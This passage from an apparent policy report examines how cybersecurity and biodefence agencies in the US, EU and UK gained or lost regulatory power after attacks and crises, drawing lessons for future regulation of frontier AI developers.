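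Some of the delay came from a funding lapse at CISA's parent department, which led CISA to postpone public meetings planned for March and April 2026, as the law firm Hunton explains in *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). But most of the argument was about the draft rule. More than three dozen federal reporting requirements already existed, and companies complained that CISA's version was too broad and would conflict with many of them. The Trump administration stalled the rule in 2025 to gather more comments. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, called the draft "not good" and said that Congress had wanted one reporting rule to replace the others, according to Federal News Network's *CISA revives push toward long-awaited cyber incident reporting rules* (2026). The Republican-led House Appropriations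 Committee, by contrast, urged CISA to finish promptly.

In September 2026 the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). Companies could then ask for changes again during the White House review, an opportunity the law firm Wiley advertised to its readers in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026).

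The earlier worked example skipped the stage between passing a law and enforcing it, when an agency has to turn a general duty into detailed requirements. CIRCIA shows that opponents get a second chance at this stage, when public attention has moved on. CISA's 2024 draft upset some of the law's supporters, even though good staff should help an agency write rules and CISA was near its peak strength. In part, CISA had claimed broad authority, as Carpenter's ambitious agencies do. That gave legislators who had voted for the law a reason to welcome the delay.

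### What caused the reporting law

The most common explanation is the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021. Criminals infected the company's business computers, and the company shut down a pipeline that carried nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Drivers queued for petrol, and the company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. Federal News Network calls this the most notable of the attacks that led Congress to act. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) adds the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers hid malicious code in a widely used program and reached several federal agencies. The security company FireEye discovered that attack in December 2020 and chose to tell the public.

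A proposal for this law existed 14 months before Colonial Pipeline shut down. In 2018 Congress set up the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a temporary body that included four sitting legislators. Its March 2020 report called for new duties on companies and a larger role for CISA, as Defense One (2020) reported. The law firm Covington, in *The Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0 Releases Its 2024 Annual Implementation Report* (2024), traces CIRCIA to recommendation 5.2.2, which asked Congress to authorise mandatory incident reporting. Outside government, the conservative Heritage Foundation's *Time for a National Cyber Incident Disclosure Requirement* used Colonial Pipeline as an example and praised the commission's proposals as a starting point.

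CISA also lobbied. Days after the pipeline attack, its acting director, Brandon Wales, told senators that Colonial had not contacted CISA, which had heard about the attack from the FBI. In September 2021 his successor, Jen Easterly, told the Senate that subpoenas were too slow and that Congress should consider fines. A leading Senate bill included heavy fines and a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but business groups wanted no fines and a 72-hour deadline, and Congress gave them both in the final law.

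The best argument for the law was that CISA had so little data. Before the law passed, a Senate committee complained that no agency could see all the attacks on US infrastructure. But CISA's work still helped, because legislators might not have noticed the gap if no agency had been trying to collect data on attacks nationwide.

By Pahle and colleagues' test, CISA contributed to the law only if it helped remove a barrier to it. One barrier was political opposition. In August 2012 a broad cybersecurity bill got 52 votes in the Senate, eight short of the 60 it needed, although its sponsors had already made its security standards voluntary. Another barrier was the need for an agency to receive the reports. CISA met that need, but the FBI could have done so too. The Justice Department attacked the reporting bill in March 2022 because the reports would go to CISA and not directly to the FBI. Companies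 probably found CISA easier to accept, since it had been helping them in the few years since its creation and couldn't prosecute anyone. CISA's record of voluntary work with companies may therefore have helped it gain the power to compel reports, and may also have kept that power weak.

The timing suggests that the attacks were the main influence on whether the law passed. Even after Colonial Pipeline, Congress dropped the measure from the annual defence bill in December 2021. It passed the measure the following March, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine and US officials began to fear retaliation. The commission probably had more influence on the law's content. This supports the claim that a government should have proposals ready before there is a chance to pass them, but a small temporary commission was enough to prepare these. A government could get proposals for AI laws without building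 a large agency, though it would need the agency later to write the detailed rule and receive the reports.

### Pipelines and water systems

Pipeline operators became subject to binding rules within three weeks of the attack. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for pipeline security, had relied on voluntary guidelines for years. In late May 2021 it ordered the most important pipeline operators to report incidents to CISA within 12 hours and to name a cybersecurity coordinator whom officials could reach at any time. In July it issued a second directive requiring specific technical protections.

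The TSA could act this quickly because it already had the legal authority. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress allowed it to issue urgent security directives without the usual public consultation. It had held this power for almost twenty years and needed only a reason to use it on pipelines. Its speed did not come from expertise. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the TSA's pipeline security branch had at one point shrunk to a single member of staff.

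The TSA's lack of expertise probably made the rules worse. Although CISA advised on the second directive, operators complained that it required measures designed for office computers and that some of these measures could disrupt the equipment that runs a pipeline. In July 2022 the TSA rewrote the directive to specify results and let each operator propose how to achieve them. By then it had also relaxed the reporting deadline from 12 hours to 24.

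The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried a similar shortcut for drinking water and failed. In March 2023 it issued a memorandum telling states to include cybersecurity in their routine inspections of water systems. It argued that existing law allowed this without a new law or a formal rule. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and two associations of water utilities joined them. They argued that the EPA had invented a new duty and skipped the required procedure, and that small utilities could not afford the work. A federal appeals court suspended the memorandum in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October.

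About six weeks later, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Staff switched to manual operation and the water stayed safe. The attack supported the EPA's case for the memorandum, but the agency did not reinstate it.

CISA offered help to both industries, so its expertise can't explain the different results. The TSA had a clear statute and dealt with about a hundred large companies. The EPA relied on a disputed reading of an old statute and faced thousands of small utilities, many owned by local governments with allies in state politics. Water utilities were the kind of organisation that resilience programmes help, yet their associations fought the rule. The utilities wanted protection but didn't want to pay for it or answer to an inspector. For AI, this suggests that legislators could do more by giving an agency a clear emergency power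 in advance than by giving it more experts, although the agency would need experts to use the power well.

### Binding law in Europe

The European Union moved more slowly. In 2004 it created ENISA, now called the EU Agency for Cybersecurity, to advise governments and EU institutions. It gave ENISA a temporary mandate and extended it several times before making the agency permanent in 2019.

Binding law on essential services came 12 years after ENISA's creation, with the NIS Directive of 2016. It required operators in fields such as energy, transport, health and water to secure their systems and report serious incidents. Its replacement, the NIS2 Directive of 2022, covers many more organisations. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours, and the maximum fine for the most important organisations must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover,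 whichever is higher. These rules are much tougher than CIRCIA's. National governments had to write the directive into their own laws by October 2024, but the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 members for missing the deadline.

The order of events fits the capacity view, since advice came first, followed by a modest law and then a stricter one. Legislators also extended existing duties to new sectors, which Pahle and colleagues would call ratcheting out. But ENISA had only a supporting part. When the Commission, which proposes EU laws, put forward the first directive in 2013, it argued that years of voluntary effort, the approach ENISA represented, had left some countries badly protected. The power to enforce the law went to national authorities, while ENISA continued to advise, coordinate and support them.

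### Britain's advisory centre

The UK deliberately kept advice and enforcement separate. Its National Cyber Security Centre, which opened in 2016 as part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, gives advice and helps the victims of attacks. After ten years, it still has no power to regulate them. When the UK adopted the EU's first cybersecurity directive in 2018, it gave enforcement to each industry's regulators.

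The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has nevertheless helped to make the case for stronger rules. In the year to August 2025 it dealt with 204 attacks it classed as nationally significant, up from 89 the year before. The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025, and MPs debated its general principles at second reading in January 2026. The bill brings data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computers under the existing rules. It sets the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines as NIS2 and raises the maximum fine to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

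Expertise didn't make legislation quick. The government had decided by November 2022 to regulate the companies that manage other organisations' computers, but it took three more years to introduce the bill. An attack can also put a bill on the agenda without the bill covering the victim's industry. The best-known British attacks of 2025 hit retailers and the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, but the bill doesn't treat shops or car factories as essential services.

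Officials at an advisory centre may prefer not to regulate, because companies are more willing to ask for help from an agency that can't fine them. UK AISI could make the same argument. A country can still pass strict laws, but someone other than the advisory centre has to want the power to enforce them.

### The cuts at CISA and the attempt to reverse them

By 2024, CISA's budget had nearly doubled in five years, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2024), a think tank that continues the Solarium Commission's work. Roughly 1,000 people then left in the first months of President Trump's second term, reducing the workforce by almost a third. The administration also proposed a budget that would have cut CISA from 3,732 posts to 2,649. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* (2026), officials justified the cuts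 by accusing CISA of censorship in its work on misinformation. As with the CDC's gun research, opponents used a small, controversial part of the agency's work as a reason to attack it, but this time most of the losses were in other parts of the agency.

The Cyber Safety Review Board never gained the power to compel evidence, and it later disappeared. President Biden ordered its creation in May 2021 to investigate major cyber incidents. In 2023 his administration asked Congress to establish the board in law and give it subpoena power, but Congress did neither. Unusually, the board investigated the makers of products as well as the victims of attacks. In 2024 it published a severe report on Microsoft, whose security failures had let Chinese hackers read US officials' email. No law protected the board, and in January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were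 investigating Chinese intrusions into US telephone companies.

FDD's *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2025) found that the share of the Solarium Commission's 82 recommendations that the government had fully implemented fell from 48% to about 35% in a year, and that nearly a quarter of those already implemented lost that status. The administration had also abolished a council that gave companies legal cover for sharing information with officials. Some infrastructure operators reduced their contact with the government as a result, which shows that voluntary cooperation also needed legal protection.

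By late 2026 the government was trying to rebuild CISA. On 25 November the White House announced that the agency had added more than 200 staff and expected to hire over 400 more, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. At a congressional hearing six days earlier, CISA was still said to be nearly 1,000 people smaller than in January 2025. If that figure counted the 200 new staff, the planned hiring would leave the agency about 600 short. In June the Homeland Security Secretary had estimated that CISA needed around 600 more employees and that hiring them could take a year. Even with more staff, CISA could have a smaller role in AI than its work would suggest. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that the agency was absent from the government's latest AI security project.

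Some members of Congress want to go further. In May, Republican Don Bacon and Democrat James Walkinshaw jointly called for CISA to grow, MeriTalk reported. At the time, policymakers were pointing to Anthropic's model Claude Mythos as evidence that frontier AI was making attacks faster and larger. After the Democrats won the House in November, Moira Bergin, one of their senior committee aides, said the incoming majority would try to reverse cuts to federal agencies and speed up the hiring of security staff. Neither statement came with an appropriation. According to MeriTalk, Bergin also said such spending is easy to cut because politicians like voters to see what they have paid for, and voters can't see that a network is secure.

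According to the capacity view, an agency's constituency will protect it. But CISA's supporters did not prevent the cuts in 2025, and their cause revived because the danger grew. This pattern is closer to the cycle of panic and neglect in public health. CIRCIA remained law throughout, but a reporting law is of little use without people to write its rule and read the reports, and CISA had to finish the rule with about a third fewer staff.

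### Powers over the defended

Nearly all of these measures bind the organisations that a hacker might attack.

| Measure | Who has to comply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US pipeline directives, 2021 | Pipeline operators | Binding within weeks |
| US incident-reporting law, 2022 | Infrastructure operators | Awaiting a final rule in November 2026 |
| US water memorandum, 2023 | States and water utilities | Withdrawn after seven months |
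| EU directives, 2016 and 2022 | Operators of essential services | Binding, but late in many countries |
| UK device-security law, 2022 | Makers and sellers of consumer devices | In force since April 2024 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, 2024 | Makers and sellers of digital products | Takes effect in stages to December 2027 |

Governments apply cybersecurity rules to the people they can reach, because the person responsible for a cyberattack is usually a criminal or a foreign spy who will not obey a reporting rule. AI is different because a frontier developer is a known company that governments can find and penalize. But an AI agency that followed CISA's path would probably gain power to question hospitals long before it could question developers. Under the strict definition, power over hospitals alone would not count as an increase in restrictive AI regulation.

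Governments have tried to restrict the makers of hacking tools, and the people who defend networks have objected. In 2013 about 40 countries agreed to put export controls on "intrusion software", mainly to stop companies selling spyware to repressive governments. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version in 2015, security companies and researchers protested that they would need licences to share the tools and information they used to find flaws. The department dropped the draft, and in 2021 it issued a much narrower rule with exemptions for defensive work.

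The objection was reasonable, since the first draft might have made networks less safe. But it also shows that defenders who rely on a dangerous tool may oppose limits on it. The same could happen with AI on a larger scale. The federal programme Gold Eagle, launched in July 2026, looks for weaknesses across US infrastructure and expands companies' access to advanced models, according to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*. Those companies, like the hospitals in the earlier example, may then want new versions without delay.

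### Laws that bind the makers of products

The Cyber Resilience Act is the main exception. It applies to almost any hardware or software sold in the EU that connects to a device or network. The maker must design the product to be secure and supply updates for a set period. It must also report severe incidents and any flaw that attackers are already exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. The reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026 and most of the others from 11 December 2027. Authorities can order a company to withdraw a product and can fine it up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

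The Act is much closer to restrictive regulation than CIRCIA is, because a company can't lawfully sell a product that fails the requirements. However, makers assess most products themselves, and only a minority, such as firewalls, need an outside assessor. In terms of the ladder, the Act imposes something like mandatory testing before release on that minority and self-certification on the rest.

The EU passed the Cyber Resilience Act 20 years after it created ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, and ENISA's influence is again hard to isolate. In 2019 the EU asked the agency to develop voluntary security certificates for products, but legislators evidently didn't wait to see whether these worked before pursuing binding rules. The Commission proposed the Act in September 2022, and the EU did not adopt its first certification scheme until January 2024.

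Britain offers better evidence for the capacity view. In 2018 the government and the National Cyber Security Centre published a voluntary code for makers of connected devices such as cameras and smart speakers. Few makers followed it fully. A 2022 Act then allowed ministers to make the code's three most important points compulsory: no universal default passwords, a public contact for reporting flaws, and a clear statement of how long the maker will supply security updates. These rules took effect in April 2024, less than six years after the code was published. The centre, an advisory body, had helped write the text that legislators later used to bind the companies that created the problem. The requirements also cost little to meet and were hard to oppose in public, since hardly anyone would defend universal default passwords.

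The United States still relies on persuasion. In 2024, CISA asked software companies to sign a non-binding pledge to make their products more secure, and dozens signed at the launch.

These product laws address a different danger from the one AI raises. They require makers to protect their products from attackers, but a frontier model could fully meet that standard and still help a customer attack someone else. The Cyber Resilience Act also generally excludes software that runs only as an online service, which is how many people use the most capable models.

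Limits on AI developers would also have less support from customers. Router buyers benefit from a law that makes routers secure, so they have a reason to support it. AI customers gain little from a rule that stops a model from helping to attack someone else, and may lose some uses they value. Support would have to come from the potential victims, including the hospitals and utilities that cyber law already regulates. They could make a stronger case if incident reports showed how often attackers used AI, and which models. CIRCIA requires reports to describe an attacker's methods where the victim knows them, but many victims won't know whether a model was involved.

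## Whether biodefence funding created supporters or opponents of restriction

Most cybersecurity laws regulate the organisations that hackers attack. Biodefence seems to support the capacity view better, because US health and agriculture agencies gained power over a source of the danger, the laboratories that keep deadly pathogens. But biodefence money also paid for many more of those laboratories, and for scientists with reasons to resist limits on their work.

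### Regulating laboratories after the anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Congress responded with the Bioterrorism Act, which passed the House by 425 votes to 1 and the Senate by 98 to 0 and became law in June 2002. The Act authorised money for hospitals, disease surveillance and stockpiles of medicine. It also tightened control of select agents, which are pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or plants. They include the organisms that cause anthrax and smallpox, and the poison ricin, according to the Federal Select Agent Program (2025), which now regulates them.

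A weaker rule existed before the 2002 Act. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, who belonged to a white supremacist group, bought plague bacteria by mail order, and the next year Congress told the CDC to regulate transfers of dangerous pathogens. Laboratories then had to register to send or receive select agents, but not to keep those they already had. In December 2002 the CDC explained that the Act extended registration to every laboratory that possessed them.

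According to CDC's *About the Federal Select Agent Program*, Congress wanted a body to make and enforce rules on who could possess, use and transfer select agents, and how and where they could do so. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture's animal and plant health service run the programme jointly. Both had mostly helped doctors and farmers deal with disease, but the programme made them regulators of laboratories that disease could escape from. Their inspectors visit the laboratories, the FBI checks everyone who will have access, and an organisation that breaks the rules can face a civil fine of up to $500,000.

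The capacity view partly predicts this. The CDC knew the pathogens and already had a register, so legislators could extend an existing duty. But the preparedness money can't have caused the new controls, because the attack led Congress to approve both in the same Act. The attack also drew attention to laboratories, since the letters contained a strain that researchers used. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, had sent them. He died in 2008 before any trial, and a National Academy of Sciences committee later found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, both the anthrax and the attacker came from the US biodefence programme.

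The rules have lasted despite their cost to scientists. Dias and colleagues (2010) estimated that research on anthrax and Ebola became two to five times as expensive per published paper after the new laws. Some of that increase may reflect a large rise in funding that took years to produce results. Officials phased in the regulations during 2003, and the program that administers them still had its powers intact twenty years later (Federal Select Agent Program, 2023).

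### More laboratories, and more people with a stake in them

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, increased its spending on biodefence research from about $50 million in 2001 to roughly $1.6 billion in 2004. Much of this research needed high-containment laboratories, which are those at the two highest of four biosafety levels (3 and 4). The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the number of level 3 laboratories registered to handle select agents grew from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008.

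Nobody knew the total number of high-containment laboratories, because those that worked only on unlisted pathogens didn't have to register. The GAO reported in 2007 and again in 2009 that no single agency was responsible for tracking the expansion or judging its combined risk. Congress had created a programme to regulate listed pathogens, but the rapid construction of laboratories, which other officials funded, was outside its remit. In 2017 the GAO added that the programme was not fully independent, because both agencies that ran it had to inspect their own laboratories.

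The expansion created a large group of people whose careers depended on access to dangerous pathogens. A congressional commission on weapons of mass destruction estimated in 2008 that nearly 15,000 people had permission to handle select agents. But the commission, which wanted much more preparation for bioterrorism, also asked for tighter oversight of high-containment laboratories. Robert Kadlec, who ran the health department's preparedness office from 2017 to 2021, also argues that the spread of such laboratories is a security problem and makes stronger biosafety standards more urgent, according to a reading list from the Center for Global Security Research (2026), part of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

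Biodefence funding therefore seems to have created both supporters and opponents of restriction. People who would have to manage an outbreak had reasons to want fewer risky experiments, while those who ran experiments had reasons to want fewer rules. The two groups argued in public for more than a decade.

### The dispute over making pathogens more dangerous

In 2011 two research teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. NIH funded both so that surveillance teams could watch for the same mutations in nature. This was gain-of-function research, which alters a pathogen in ways that may make it more harmful or better at spreading.

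The first push for restriction came from inside biodefence. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which the government had created after the anthrax attacks, asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details needed to repeat the work. Its chairman, Paul Keim, was a geneticist who had helped the FBI analyse the anthrax in the letters. Tom Inglesby and other epidemic preparedness specialists also argued against the experiments. NIH's director, Francis Collins, and its head of infectious disease research, Anthony Fauci, defended them in a newspaper article. The board changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, voting 12 to 6 in Fouchier's case, and the journals published both papers in full.

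Laboratory accidents reopened the argument in 2014. In June, a CDC laboratory sent colleagues anthrax samples that it had failed to kill, which may have exposed dozens of staff. A few weeks later, government scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. A group that included the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called for a halt to experiments that could create a pandemic pathogen, while a rival group, mostly virologists and other microbiologists, defended the research. That October, the White House paused new federal funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS.

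The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a policy of reviewing such proposals one at a time before funding them. NIH and many virologists had wanted the work to resume, while Lipsitch and other critics had wanted a stricter and more open process. Only a handful of projects went through the review in the next few years.

Covid-19 brought politicians into the dispute, especially Republicans who suspected that the virus had escaped from a Wuhan laboratory that had received NIH money. The virus's origin remains contested. The biosecurity advisory board recommended wider oversight in 2023, while 156 virologists published a defence of their field. In May 2024 the White House science office issued a broader policy, to take effect a year later. The day before it was due to start, President Trump signed an executive order that stopped federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function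 research and told officials to replace the policy.

The replacement, which NIH announced on 28 July 2026, is the strictest so far. It prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving certain outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, if the consequences for society could be severe. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research*, it could apply to any biological agent, whereas earlier rules relied mainly on lists of agents. Institutions must check all their life sciences research against the criteria. Those that break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

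In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, welcomed the ban and noted that it covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. The American Society for Microbiology, now called ASM, objected. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that ASM warned that stopping some of this research would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks, and that its chief strategy officer proposed investing in safer facilities and training instead. This is an example of the replacement view, because an organisation that represents the people being regulated offered preparation as the alternative to a ban.

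Some borderline experiments probably do help vaccine development, so ASM's position doesn't prove self-interest. But it resembles security researchers' objections to export controls on hacking tools. In both fields, some of the strongest opposition came from defenders who used the dangerous materials or tools in their own work.

The preparedness experts who wanted limits had more influence on what the limits covered than on whether they were adopted. Wain-Hobson points out that most of the seven categories in the 2026 ban appeared in the Fink Report, a 2004 National Academies study of how to keep biology from being misused. Experts had already supplied a usable definition of what to restrict, but the pressure to apply it as a funding ban came from laboratory accidents, a pandemic and a president whose supporters distrusted the biodefence establishment.

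Funding also gave the government its means of enforcement. Officials were paying for so much of the research that they could stop it without an act of Congress. The policy doesn't cover laboratories that take no federal money, though a group of officials will consider whether to extend it. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Frontier AI developers raise most of their money privately, so a government would have much less funding to withhold if it tried to restrict them in the same way.

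### Emergency powers after Covid-19

Preparation for bioterrorism also gave officials more power over the public. After the anthrax letters, the CDC commissioned a model law that proposed powers for state governments to use in a health emergency, such as quarantining people, closing premises and taking control of medical supplies. Most states adopted at least part of it. In 2020 state and local officials used both old and new powers to close schools and businesses and to require masks.

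Many legislatures then took some of those powers away. Kaiser Health News counted at least 26 states that had passed laws permanently weakening public health authority by September 2021, and the Washington Post counted at least 30 by early 2023. Ohio's legislature overrode the governor's veto to give itself the power to cancel health orders. Idaho let elected county commissioners veto countywide health orders.

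The 2019 Global Health Security Index, which ranked the United States first, gave little warning of this. It mostly scored whether a country had suitable plans, laboratories, staff and legal arrangements. The 2021 edition ranked the United States first again but gave it the lowest possible score for public confidence in government. Even when an agency has expertise and legal authority, the public may not tolerate their use.

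The backlash was partly a response to the use of authority, but partisanship also played a role. Republicans controlled nearly all the legislatures that passed these laws, and the pandemic had become a partisan issue. Some of the laws may also be reasonable, because an unelected official should perhaps need approval for an order that lasts for months. But the number of states involved is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the capacity view, in which a disaster lets experienced agencies gain power. Here the disaster drew attention to powers the agencies already had, and opponents of those powers organised.

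Federal officials had trouble in court as well. In August 2021 the Supreme Court blocked a CDC ban on evictions, which the agency had based on a 1944 law about stopping the spread of disease. The law listed measures such as fumigation and pest extermination, and the Court doubted that it gave the CDC such broad authority. Like the EPA in its memorandum on water systems, the CDC had stretched an old statute to cover a new problem.

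The select agent rules survived the same period without comparable losses. They apply to a few hundred organisations under a specific law, and most voters have never heard of them, whereas school closures and mask rules affected almost everyone. An AI agency that could delay the release of an unfinished model would be more like the select agent programme, while one that switched off a chatbot millions of people used for work would be closer to the health officials of 2020 and could lose the power soon after using it. Legislators could reduce this risk by keeping the power narrow and putting a time limit on each order, though a company could still try to wait the order out.

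### DNA suppliers who want a law

Companies that make synthetic DNA provide the clearest example of voluntary protection creating support for binding rules. Researchers order genetic sequences from them. Someone could try to order part of a dangerous virus, so many suppliers check each sequence against a database of known threats and check who the customer is.

Nucleic acid screening began with private organisations. In 2002 scientists built poliovirus from chemically synthesised DNA (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, 2026). By the mid-2000s private groups had written screening software, and suppliers formed consortia to share it. The US government first issued guidance in 2010, as voluntary best practice.

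Fear of AI then helped turn the guidance into a condition of funding. President Biden called for stronger safeguards in his 2023 order on AI, and in 2024 the White House science office issued a framework that required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened. Suppliers were to check sequences of 200 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) at first, and of 50 or more from October 2026. But in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

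They took 15 months longer than that. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new policy, issued on 5 November 2026, as tougher in several respects. Suppliers to federally funded researchers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that the measurement agency NIST has verified. NIST will test the software and the suppliers' checks by trying to defeat them, whereas the earlier system relied largely on companies vouching for themselves. Except for limited offline use, machines that print DNA inside a laboratory may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

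Technical capacity matters because a screening requirement achieves little if nobody can tell good screening from bad. The Nuclear Threat Initiative counts NIST's standards and testing among the policy's main strengths. But the policy makes NIST's work "subject to the availability of funding", and a future administration could revise the entire policy. It also doesn't cover privately funded buyers, so a supplier that serves only those buyers has little reason to pay for screening and can undercut one that does.

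Major US suppliers have endorsed a law that would cover the whole market because they already pay for screening and want their competitors to pay for it too. Policy feedback worked much as the capacity view predicts, because years of voluntary practice turned companies that might have fought regulation into supporters of it. Bruce Yandle's theory of industries that support rules alongside moral campaigners fits equally well. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) lists industry support as a source of political momentum and regulatory capture as a risk. For example, suppliers could press for standards that suit their own software.

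Even with that support, Congress had not passed a screening law by mid-November 2026. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced S. 3741 in January 2026. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require suppliers to screen both orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). A House bill, H.R. 10197, has similar aims, and each bill has sponsors from both parties. If they don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, they will have to be reintroduced. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants legislators to combine the two bills and pass the result early in the new Congress.

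More than 16 years have passed since the 2010 guidance. Mehta and Hopkins cite gridlock in Congress as one of the main obstacles, which expertise can do little to fix. If a measure with bipartisan sponsors, industry support and a tested technology can be delayed this long, a licensing law that AI developers oppose could be delayed much longer.

A DNA law would still not regulate AI models. In late 2025, researchers showed that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that they kept their function but their genetic sequences got past most commercial screening programs. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) describes this result and notes that no federal framework requires AI developers to evaluate biological risk before releasing a model. So far, concern about AI-designed pathogens has produced firmer rules for DNA buyers and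 sellers than for AI developers.

### Stricter rules from a smaller staff

The restrictions of 2026 came from a White House that had lost most of its biosecurity staff. As many as 30 people there worked on biological security at the end of the Biden administration. After the cuts, the White House at times had no official working only on biological security, according to a Washington Post report summarised in the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat*. The Atlantic Council considers the loss of staff a mistake, though it notes that presidents often reorganise this work and that moving pandemic preparedness into the National Security Council put it alongside the rest of biodefence.

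Congress had tried to make part of this capacity permanent. In 2022 it passed a law creating the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, but the law did not guarantee the office any staff. The office had 15 employees at its peak in 2024 and none from mid-2025, after the official Trump had appointed to lead it resigned. *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* (NOTUS) reports that the administration sent one health official to run it in July 2026. Participants at a Center for Global Security Research workshop (2026) heard that US biosecurity policy had had clear direction and momentum two years earlier, and that the government had since stood down several of the institutions responsible for it. Public health often goes through a cycle of panic and neglect, but this decline was quick even by that standard, coming only a few years after Covid-19.

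The cuts probably delayed the administration's own restrictions. Trump's May 2025 order set deadlines of 90 to 180 days for new rules. A former official told NOTUS that the rules were late because the people working on them kept leaving, and several others recalled that the pandemic office had helped finish biological security policies under Biden. The gain-of-function policy appeared almost 11 months after its deadline, and more than a year after the order. One anonymous official's explanation is limited evidence, and a workable definition of dangerous research would have taken anyone a long time to write. But the delay is a useful test of the capacity view, because the president had asked for the limits and political support wasn't the obstacle.

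The same episode is evidence against the stronger claim that a government needs a large preparedness staff before it will restrict anything. Both policies were issued, and both are stricter in important ways than those they replaced. Staffing seems to have affected how quickly the rules arrived more than whether they did. Whether so few officials can enforce the rules is a separate question, because research agencies and NIST will have to do most of that work.

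Thin staffing also changes where officials get their information. The Daily Beast, summarising the same Washington Post report, says that OpenAI had recently briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risk. Developers should tell the government what their models can do, but officials without their own specialists will find it hard to notice what a briefing leaves out, and they will be relying on a company they may need to restrict.

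### What preparedness experts want from AI developers

If preparation creates advocates for AI regulation, people who have spent their careers on preparedness should be asking for it. *Deterrence by Resilience*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in August 2026, is a good place to check. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, who led the work, was President Biden's homeland security adviser. The contributors include Beth Cameron, who ran biodefence policy at the National Security Council, and Ashish Jha, who coordinated the White House response to Covid-19 (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026). The report mainly argues that a country makes a biological attack less attractive if it can prevent, detect, trace and recover from one.

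They do ask for binding rules on AI models. The table compares their principal recommendations with the ladder of restrictiveness.

| Recommendation | Who would have to comply | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity evaluations before deployment | Developers of models above set levels of computing power and biological capability | Mandatory testing, if someone can delay a release |
| Monitoring for misuse and reporting incidents | The same developers | Mandatory incident reporting |
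| More openness about biological training data | AI developers | Disclosure |
| Screening of DNA orders and customers | DNA suppliers | None, since it doesn't bind AI developers |
| Tax credits, preference in government contracts and protection from liability | Nobody; these reward audits and other safeguards | None |

These experts present resilience and regulation as parts of one programme. They also want CAISSI (then called CAISI), the federal centre that tests AI models, or a similar body to have the power to set standards for evaluations. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that people who work on preparedness lose interest in restrictions.

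However, the principal recommendations leave out the strongest restrictions, such as requiring a licence to train or release a model or giving regulators the power to halt training. They require a test before deployment but don't specify what happens to a model that does badly. The protection from liability could also weaken the legal pressure on developers, if a company could qualify for it by commissioning an audit that missed a serious problem.

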